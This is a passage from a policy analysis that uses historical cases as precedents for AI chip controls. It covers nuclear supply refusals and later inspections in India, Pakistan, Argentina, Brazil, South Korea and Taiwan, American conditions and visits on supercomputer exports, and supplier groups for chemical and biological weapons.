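The fuel dispute over Tarapur, India's American-built power station, probably did more to shape India's view of American promises. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the station with enriched uranium for thirty years, and India agreed to use no other. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then barred nuclear exports to states that the treaty did not recognize as nuclear-weapon states, unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not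 supplied. After a grace period, the act applied to existing contracts too. India regarded this as a breach of the 1963 agreement.

President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had unanimously refused to license them, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur kept running and remained under inspection, but India did not open any other facilities to inspectors. The 1978 act had also declared a national policy of assuring fuel to states with effective non-proliferation policies. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the act had not been "widely accepted abroad".

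The suppliers' 1992 rule, which required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, was harder to get around. It cut India off from nuclear commerce completely, according to *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India's NSG Bid* (2016), published by IDSA, an Indian defence institute. But the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, reports that Russia tested the rule by exporting to India, and China later did so by exporting to Pakistan.

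India opened more of its reactors to inspectors only when suppliers offered to end the refusal. In 2005 the United States proposed to resume civil nuclear trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rule for India in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter terms. By 2014 India had placed 14 of the 22 reactors in its separation plan under IAEA safeguards. Foreign suppliers had provided or were building six of those 14, and these would have been inspected anyway, so the waiver added inspections at only the eight Indian-built reactors. The other eight reactors in the plan stayed closed to inspectors, as did the plants that make material for weapons. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

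India also asked for protection against another fuel cutoff like the one at Tarapur. The United States promised to help it build up a reserve of fuel and to bring in other suppliers if deliveries stopped. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA mentions unspecified "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel is interrupted. To get inspectors in after 2008, suppliers thus had to offer India more, and possibly accept weaker terms, than if India had trusted them.

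India then applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which would have given it a vote, and Pakistan applied as well. At the group's Seoul meeting in June 2016, China led the opposition to India, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could block India's admission because the group decides by consensus. Kissinger had offered that rule to persuade France to join, and it now helped keep India out.

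### Pakistan

Pakistan launched its weapons programme in January 1972, more than two years before the Indian test and before the suppliers organized. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Canada cut off fuel for Pakistan's only power reactor, near Karachi, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself.

By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistani agents then bought what they needed piece by piece, often through third countries or in forms that no control list yet covered. Pakistan could probably enrich uranium for a bomb by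 the mid-1980s, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan's network later turned from buying to selling. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network used a trading company in Dubai and had parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged for a ship carrying some of those parts to be diverted to Italy. Libya renounced its programme two months later and let inspectors in.

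Pakistani officials blamed Khan and other individuals, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this, because the government had shown interest in exporting centrifuges. Gheorghe also sees the episode as a sign of the group's strength, since suppliers outside it could do little more than supply each other. But those supplies still helped North Korea towards a bomb and gave Iran the means to enrich uranium.

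Pakistan has let inspectors into its imported civilian plants, including the reactors it bought from China, but not into the plants that supply its weapons programme. India's exemption gave Pakistan a new grievance, because Pakistan has never received one like it. The *Daily Times* reports that Pakistan wants a civilian nuclear deal too.

### Argentina and Brazil

Refusal plausibly led Argentina to start a secret enrichment programme. Under the 1978 act, the United States withheld enriched uranium for Argentine research reactors. Argentina secretly began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and announced it in November 1983, a few weeks before its military government left office. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that scholars still debate whether Argentina ever intended to build a weapon.

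Brazil had lost confidence in American fuel supplies earlier, when the United States stopped guaranteeing new ones in 1974. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant from West Germany. Urenco's Dutch partner opposed the transfer of centrifuges, so Brazil got a different enrichment process that never worked commercially. From 1979 the Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges outside the inspected programme, and the government revealed in 1987 that it could enrich uranium.

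Neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both called discriminatory, and each was worried about the other. After civilian governments returned in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants. In July 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement that December brought in the IAEA and covered all nuclear material in both countries.

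Equality seems to have mattered, since two governments that had rejected the treaty as unequal accepted similarly broad inspection once each could inspect the other. But they also had other reasons to accept inspection. Both countries were short of money, their new civilian leaders wanted control over the armed forces, and West Germany had announced in 1990 that it would require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Pressure from suppliers may therefore have made an agreement more attractive, though it had not produced one for over a decade. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

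Brazil has continued to refuse the Additional Protocol. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024), this agreement between the IAEA and a single state gives inspectors more authority than the basic safeguards do, so they can look for undeclared work as well as check declared material. The state has to describe more of its activities, such as uranium mining and relevant research, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples.

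Brazil objects to the Additional Protocol because it has already renounced nuclear weapons, while the states that have them are not disarming. It also wants to protect its centrifuge design and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA eventually agreed to an inspection method that left much of the equipment covered. When the suppliers tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2011, they accepted a regional arrangement in place of the Additional Protocol. This suited Argentina and Brazil, which by then were members of the suppliers' group and could block any change to its rules.

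### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea gave up its plan to buy a reprocessing plant because the suppliers acted together and it depended on them for much more than that plant. It had become interested in a nuclear weapons option in 1969, when the Nixon administration began reducing American forces abroad, and it sought the reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. Gheorghe recounts how the United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors if the French deal went ahead, and the United States threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

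South Korea still got a large nuclear power industry. Canada made its reactor sale conditional on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sale went through after South Korea ratified in 1975. The suppliers refused the technology they feared most and used the others as a reward for accepting inspection. Even so, South Korean scientists carried out small enrichment experiments without telling the IAEA. South Korea disclosed some of this work in 2004, after its Additional Protocol came into force.

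Taiwan started weapons work in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. In 1973, under American pressure, it dropped a plan to buy a West German reprocessing plant. Later in the decade, the United States made it dismantle a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1988 a senior scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence of renewed work. American officials then had Taiwan shut down the Canadian research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

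Both governments relied on the United States for protection against a neighbour. A country that buys AI chips and also depends on an American alliance may be in a similar position, but Malaysia and Indonesia have no such alliance to lose.

### What buyers asked for together

In 1980 the IAEA's board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out how to make nuclear supply reliable without helping anyone build a bomb. All IAEA members could take part, so buyers now had a forum where suppliers had to answer them. But suppliers wanted to be able to tighten their conditions as new dangers appeared, and buyers wanted terms that nobody could change once a contract was signed. The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on principles of supply. At the IAEA's General Conference that year, a delegate complained that developing countries gained less from peaceful nuclear energy the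 better they kept their treaty obligations.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of states formed to stay out of the Cold War alliances, has resisted attempts to make the Additional Protocol compulsory. In a paper for the 2026 review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argued that extra safeguards must not "undermine, condition or in any way negatively affect" the rights of members that have already renounced nuclear weapons. The movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (May 2026) again called for disarmament alongside non-proliferation.

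The group opposes suppliers adding new conditions for states that have met their treaty obligations while offering better terms to India, which never joined the treaty. It does not oppose inspection or conditions on supply in themselves. More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, and Indonesia, which delivered the statement, has had one since 1999. In the same paper, the group insists that states outside the treaty should get no nuclear cooperation unless they accept both the treaty and comprehensive safeguards, which is stricter than the deal the suppliers gave India.

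The United States met the same resistance in 2006, when it announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. A few countries would make nuclear fuel and take it back after use, and the rest would lease it and forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The plan was supposed to discourage new enrichment plants, but Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa showed fresh interest in enrichment, apparently in part because they did not want to be permanently classed among the countries that could not enrich. Under the partnership's 2007 statement of principles, participants would not give up any rights.

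Proposals for fuel banks raised similar suspicions. A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium for a country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The IAEA's board approved a Russian reserve in 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil and Egypt among the opponents. A year later it approved a bank under the agency's control by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. That bank, in Kazakhstan, received its uranium in 2019. States do not have to give up enrichment to use it, which made it easier to accept but less useful for preventing new enrichment plants.

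### Did refusal keep states from the bomb?

India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan had all started work towards a weapon, or at least towards the means to make one, before suppliers refused them, so the refusals cannot have created their ambitions. Those ambitions help explain why suppliers refused. Argentina and Brazil are more plausible cases of refusal doing harm.

| State | What suppliers refused | What the state built or bought instead | Inspections it later accepted |
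|---|---|---|---|
| India | American fuel, then almost all nuclear goods | Its own reactors; fuel from France and Russia | 14 of 22 reactors, after the 2008 exemption |
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant; Canadian fuel | Centrifuges from smuggled parts; Chinese reactors | Imported civilian plants only |
| Argentina | American enriched uranium | A secret enrichment plant | All nuclear material, from the 1991 agreements; no Additional Protocol |
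| Brazil | American fuel guarantees; Urenco centrifuges | Its own centrifuges | The same as Argentina |
| South Korea | French reprocessing plant | Canadian and American power reactors | All nuclear material; later the Additional Protocol |
| Taiwan | West German reprocessing plant | A small laboratory, which it had to dismantle | All nuclear material, with American checks as well |

Refusal clearly slowed some programmes. American analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years, until the French sale collapsed. Gheorghe counts twelve states between 1975 and 1980 that wanted a bomb or the means to make one quickly, or already had those means. Gheorghe thinks many more would have succeeded without the suppliers' group.

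Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this protection no longer works, because nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, and can hide it easily. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Kemp counts 14 countries that developed centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, although poor organization held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as insecurity and status.

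However, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, maintains that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and depended on foreign procurement. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event that regional powers are among those who give sensitive help to would-be nuclear states. Kemp's claim is about what a state could do with time and decent management, but most governments in a hurry would still rather buy, and export controls can delay them by years.

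Kemp's argument suggests that controls on AI chips lose their effect once the excluded state's own industry is good enough. The centrifuge a bomb-maker needs has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has kept improving. Leading AI chips, by contrast, keep improving, so a state without access has to keep advancing to match them. But older or domestically made chips may be enough once dangerous training needs less computing power.

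### What the statistics show

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) supports refusing nuclear supplies. It uses more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to show that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially when they faced security threats.

Miller looked more narrowly at power reactors, using one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.25 per cent for countries without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the result, to 0.51 per cent for countries with reactors and 0.20 per cent for those without. There were only about 15 new programmes in some 6,200 observations, so a single case can change these percentages a good deal. Miller found no clear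 difference after controlling for wealth and industrial capacity. Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued a bomb.

Miller's explanation is that a nuclear energy programme makes it easier to build a weapon, but also draws scrutiny from intelligence agencies and inspectors and leaves the country with fuel supplies it could lose. A supplier that refuses everything gives up a way to monitor the country and leverage over it. Israel, North Korea and Syria all pursued weapons through secret programmes, with no nuclear power industry to monitor.

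Sanctions show a similar pattern. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller used data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had failed to stop existing programmes but had deterred new ones. States that depended on the United States mostly did not start programmes, so the sanctions failed against isolated governments with little to lose. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics, 2018), a briefing based on more than 8,000 observations from 1945 to 2012, concludes, however, that the most common coercive tactics do more to risk proliferation than to encourage states to reverse course, because a tactic's effect depends mostly on how it changes the target's sense of security. Both could be right if threats deter dependent states from starting a programme but make frightened states that have already started more determined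 to continue.

Going without nuclear supplies does not by itself seem to push states towards weapons. In Miller's data, countries with no power reactor built or under construction account for more than 5,400 observations but only about 11 new weapons programmes. Most of those countries had probably never asked for a reactor, so the data are weaker evidence about states that asked and were refused.

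### Did refusal make states more willing to be inspected?

These statistics are all about weapons, and a state without a bomb can still keep inspectors out. The evidence on willingness to accept inspection comes mostly from individual cases. South Korea accepted inspection of all its nuclear material when Canada offered reactors in return. During the 34 years in which suppliers mostly refused to trade with India, it opened almost nothing of its own to inspectors. It opened eight more reactors when the suppliers offered to resume trade. Refusal gave that offer some of its value, since India was short of uranium, but the offer was needed to get India to accept the additional inspections.

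Argentina and Brazil fit this less well. Suppliers' demands may have helped, but the two governments designed their inspection system themselves, probably mainly to reassure each other.

Resentment over the refusals appears to have affected states' acceptance of later inspection rules more than of the original ones. Brazil accepts inspection of all its nuclear material but not the later Additional Protocol, and the Non-Aligned Movement defends its members' right to make that choice. Nobody can say how much of this comes from past refusals. Brazil would have commercial and military secrets to protect even if the United States had never withheld fuel.

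After being refused nuclear supplies, Argentina, Brazil and India built their own plants, which no supplier had any right to inspect. Years passed before an agreement covered even some of those plants. Likewise, if a state that cannot buy American chips makes its own, the United States gains no right to count them.

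## What happened when the United States put conditions on supercomputers?

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI chips because their danger also depends on what the owner runs on them. The same machine can forecast the weather or help design a nuclear warhead. From the mid-1980s, when the United States sold supercomputers to countries it did not fully trust, it set conditions on how they could be used, and in the late 1990s its officials went to check on the machines.

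### The Cray sale to India

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. American officials feared that India would use it for weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative deal in December 1986. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the United States had apparently dropped its demands that Americans operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India had called both demands an infringement of its sovereignty. It had also shown interest in a Japanese model, which probably improved its bargaining position.

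India asked for the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States approved a $20 million sale of the single-processor XMP-14 instead, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models used identical processors and that the smaller machine met India's needs.

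The computer went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it was under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. The limits on users had some effect. According to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), the Indian press reported in May 1992 that engineers had been refused time on the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles. The manufacturer, Cray Research, cited these reports as proof that the safeguards worked, while the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness".

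India may have had to hand over records of use, but this is less certain because the governments kept the details of their tentative deal secret. Such records were a normal condition at the time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, lists the usual safeguards as 24-hour surveillance, software that audited the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it.

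### India builds its own

Cray built a second machine in about 1990, this one for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies then argued for two years about how to prevent its misuse, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer for the machine, whose technology was by then eleven years old.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build an Indian supercomputer. It spent $10 million on the project, the same as the price of the undelivered Cray. C-DAC's PARAM machines linked as many as 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that by 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though far weaker than the best Crays. It cost $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany had bought one.

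A Cray official said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American firms. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group that campaigned for tighter controls, thought the outcome vindicated the policy, since India had been forced to develop its own machine. Both assumed that American policy was the cause, but the dates only partly support this. C-DAC was selling PARAMs from 1991, so the collapse of the second sale cannot have prompted the project. The long dispute over the first sale could have, since C-DAC began work a few months after that dispute ended. But two other Indian laboratories had started programmes by about 1986, before the United States had approved or refused anything. Cheap microprocessors were also making it possible for many countries to build parallel computers. India would probably have built them anyway, but the American restrictions gave it a reason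 to do so sooner and with more public money.

PARAM was an imperfect alternative to American supercomputers. C-DAC's customers had to adapt their programs to it, and in 1996 even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work. By then the United States had relaxed its controls, and an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore that year, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). Indian scientists were still wary. One former C-DAC researcher told Martin and Raghuram that if Indian laboratories bought Crays, they would neglect their own development, and the United States might then refuse to sell them the next model.

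The United States also knew less about PARAM than about the computers it sold. American officials believed PARAM ran at about 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the standard measure at the time), but they were denied access to test it, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

### Brazil and Israel

Brazil and Israel, like India, were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they asked for supercomputers in the late 1980s. In 1989 the United States refused Cray a licence to supply the Technion, an Israeli university whose physicists, American officials said, had also worked at the Dimona nuclear complex. Cray later won approval to supply a network that linked Israel's main universities, including the Technion, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. (The Wisconsin Project is Milhollin's group.)

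The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer wanted to buy an IBM supercomputer. The Commerce and State Departments supported the sale, but the Energy Department and the arms control agency opposed it. Supporters argued that American inspectors could prevent misuse. *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?* (1990), a New York Times opinion article, countered that inspectors would probably miss any misuse, because the programs that calculate air flow around an aircraft's nose also work for a missile's.

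The United States linked access to supercomputers to an existing agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 the White House said that strict safeguards would apply to some states, such as those that had not signed the treaty (Fitzwater, 1991). This gave states one more reason to join, but probably a small one. Brazil did not join until 1998, and India and Israel never did.

### The agreement with Japan

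American conditions would have achieved little if buyers could turn to Japan, the only other country making supercomputers in the early 1980s. In 1984 the United States and Japan secretly agreed to make every foreign sale conditional on denying access to nationals of the communist countries under Western embargo. West Germany also took part.

Japan also applied the rule at home, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen visa applications. The United States had no such rule, although 65 of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department were in the country. Scientists from the embargoed countries had used some of them for hundreds of hours. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of formerly secret papers, contains a warning that it would be hard to keep Japan and West Germany in the arrangement unless the United States at least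 closed its government-owned machines to these users. Most agencies agreed to do this, but the Energy Department and the White House science office wanted a briefing first. Officials put off a decision on university computers until they had consulted academics.

So a supplier that puts conditions on access can come under pressure to accept those conditions itself. Here the pressure came from another supplier that could have undercut the United States, and India had no comparable leverage.

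In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced a list of named machines with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. Goodman and colleagues describe five levels of safeguards, from none for sales between the two countries to a full set for sales to countries such as Iran, though those sales would usually be refused. The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. The State Department later suggested ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a looser limit, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*.

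### Tiers and speed limits

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for supercomputer exports, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three groups. Buyers in the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Those in the second, which included much of Latin America and Africa, needed one only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

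Sellers now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997. Some sellers judged badly or broke the law, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and the department had to visit each computer after delivery.

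### What the visits found

The act set no deadline for the visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the 390 computers that American companies exported in the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
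| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Of the 286 computers that nobody had visited, officials could not visit 187 because of China's rules. They had requested or planned visits to another 90. Seven were cancelled orders or were not covered by the law, and two were under investigation because a distributor had apparently sold them to a military user. All 104 completed visits had favourable results.

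India had the highest share of visits among the main buyers, and its other nine visits were scheduled for the following year. A decade earlier it had rejected surprise inspections as an affront to its sovereignty, and the United States had sanctioned it for its nuclear tests in May 1998. Buyers that resent a supplier will evidently sometimes still admit its inspectors, at least when the inspectors give notice and the buyers want the goods.

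A typical team of two agents spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. They noted the computer's serial number, checked whether anyone had upgraded it, and asked who had remote access and why. They also looked for signs of military ownership, such as security that seemed too strict for a business.

None of this could establish what the computer had been calculating. Energy Department officials told GAO that a computer's use is easy to conceal and that the visiting officials had no specific training in computers. Experts could have examined the machine's internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive. Some licences allowed the United States to inspect activity logs, arrive at short notice or monitor the machine remotely. But the Commerce Department told GAO that it no longer reviewed logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. It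 considered these checks the exporter's responsibility.

At least one exporter took its responsibility for monitoring seriously. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM engineer, told The Next Platform that he worked as "a supercomputer policeman" at China's weather service. The American export licence required a US citizen to check the logs, which recorded each program's name and how long it ran. Every three months Christidis sorted the programs into categories and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which forwarded it to the US government. He never found anything suspicious. These checks were close to the log checks that researchers now propose for AI training, and China allowed them. But Christidis already worked at the site and knew weather software well, and users could have given their programs false names.

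### China's position

China at first refused all visits, citing sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to a non-binding arrangement with the Commerce Department, but American officials still could not check 82 later shipments because the buyers had no Chinese end-user certificate. American rules did not require sellers to obtain one until 1999.

*Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), GAO testimony to the Senate, describes how China interpreted the arrangement. China could decline any request for a check. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only if invited. China would choose the date and would allow no check more than six months after the computer arrived. Under these terms, a buyer could have moved the computer after six months without risking an American visit.

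Like China, Britain, Germany and France wanted to do their own checks and kept American inspectors out. The three allies inspected the computers themselves and sent the results to Washington, which accepted the arrangement. Accepting the same arrangement with China would have required the United States to trust China's results more than it trusted the buyer.

### Why the visits never became international

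The export rules became partly multilateral. The United States and Japan coordinated their licences, and in 1996 both joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 states exchanged information about exports of arms and sensitive technology. The United States continued to make the visits itself, except for those that the European allies made.

Faster hardware is part of the explanation. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the speed at which the 1997 law had required a visit. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster, as India had done. The government kept raising its thresholds, and in 2006 it deleted the special section on high-performance computers from its export regulations, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of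 New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. Johnson points out that the administration's 1999 report justified looser limits on the grounds that the faster machines were too common to control, even though it listed military uses for them, such as aircraft design and submarine detection.

But hardware cannot be the whole explanation. GAO found in 1998 that third-tier countries still could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. By then, the United States had been attaching safeguards to supercomputers for over a decade, longer than the eight years between the first American nuclear supply agreements and the first transfer of inspections to the IAEA.

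Distrust does not explain it well either. China and India objected to American inspectors, but that was a reason to try international ones. There is little sign that the United States ever offered them, whereas its nuclear supply agreements from 1956 included a promise to consult about transferring inspections to an international agency.

The lack of a treaty probably mattered most. The IAEA could take over nuclear inspections because it had a statute and, later, a treaty that defined what states must not do with the material. No agreement restricted what states could compute. Even the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty prohibits explosions but not simulations, which the United States was counting on to maintain its own weapons. An international inspector in the 1990s would have had no common rule to apply, whereas a limit on AI training would provide one.

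## Did conditions on chemicals, missiles and air travel lead to wider agreements?

Chemicals are a fairer test than supercomputers of whether suppliers' conditions help or hinder a wider agreement. Governments had been discussing a ban on chemical weapons since 1968, but nobody was negotiating a treaty on computing when American officials inspected supercomputers. Biological weapons, missiles and air travel allow the same comparison, with different results.

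### Chemicals

In 1984 a UN team confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas in its war with Iran, and news reports suggested that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western companies. Exporting countries brought in controls, but these differed between countries. According to the Australia Group's *History*, buyers were soon trying to get around the controls, so Australia proposed a meeting to align them. Fifteen exporting states met at the Australian embassy in Brussels in June 1985.

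The Australia Group formed as a supplier group for goods that could help make chemical weapons, and it later covered biological weapons too. McCormack, in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, describes it as an informal gathering with no written agreement. It does not send out inspectors. By the early 1990s, its members had agreed to license exports of 54 chemicals that have peaceful uses but can also be used in weapons.

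The group's members presented it as a way to slow the spread of chemical weapons until a treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons for all its members and required those with stockpiles to destroy them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared chemical plants, and any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country.

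Developing states objected that the Australia Group's export controls clashed with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XI of the treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and know-how for peaceful purposes. A state that had given up chemical weapons and admitted inspectors could reasonably ask why it still needed a licence from a group it did not belong to. An American official, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, replied that the group offered "another layer of control" consistent with the treaty.

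The Australia Group had tried to answer the complaint before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. On 6 August 1992 it pledged at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, to review its restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with the treaty. A September 1993 editorial, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, took the pledge seriously and called the group a "stop-gap". It also warned that the group would look discriminatory because its 25 members included no African state and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

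The group continued to operate after the pledge. In December 1992, four months later, members agreed that it had a "continuing and important role", according to an Australia Group statement. The Australia Group (1994) then argued that its controls were already consistent with Article XI because they were aimed only at weapons. In June 2002, five years after the treaty took effect, the group adopted new export guidelines, according to the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002). Members could say that they had never promised anything to states that might be cheating. But the pledge left members to judge who was cheating, even though the treaty had created inspectors to do that.

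Other states joined the treaty even though this kind of conduct should make them doubt a supplier's promises. Most of them ratified after the 1994 statement, when they could see that the controls would continue. The treaty had 192 members by 2017. The complaint has persisted, and at the treaty members' twenty-ninth annual conference, Australia's ambassador, Gregory French, was still defending the group in a statement under the Article XI agenda item.

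The treaty also has its own trade conditions. For the first three years, members needed an end-use certificate to sell sensitive chemicals listed in the treaty's Schedule 2 to a state outside it. After that, they could not trade these chemicals with non-members at all. Unlike the Australia Group's conditions, these have a clear exit, which is to join the treaty. They applied to powerful states too. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the treaty partly because they would otherwise have lost exports, and the United States ratified it four days before it came into force.

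The American draft that became the basis for the treaty's negotiating text dates from 1984, a year before the Australia Group first met. Iraq's attacks helped prompt both, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than either, so it would be wrong to credit the group with the treaty. Australia was still able to act as a broker while running the group. In March 1992 it presented a complete draft with a compromise on every unresolved issue, and McCormack thinks the talks would not have ended that year without it. McCormack's article is about Australian initiatives, so it may overstate Australia's role. The group's licensing experience was also useful, since the treaty requires all its members to control exports.

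### Biology

The Australia Group controls biological goods as well, so the same supplier group faced a second negotiation, and this one failed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a 200-page compromise text in March 2001. It would have required members to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept a few randomly chosen visits a year, and allow investigations of suspected weapons work. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that on 25 July the United States announced that it could not support the text "even with changes". The talks collapsed within weeks.

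Export controls were part of the dispute over the draft protocol. Some non-aligned states wanted a way to review and overturn refusals to sell them biotechnology, and one delegation suggested dissolving separate export control groups once the protocol took effect. Earlier in 2001, the Acronym Institute had described some positions on this question as "diametrically opposed". The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, listed attacks on the Australia Group among the reasons for rejecting the draft.

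But the draft protocol mostly reflected the suppliers' position. GAO found that it required members to have export controls and supported the efforts of the Australia Group, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003). The State Department insisted that members could have used the protocol to challenge refusals, but GAO rechecked the text and found no procedure for doing so. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) points out that Mahley was objecting to another delegation's statement, not to anything in the draft.

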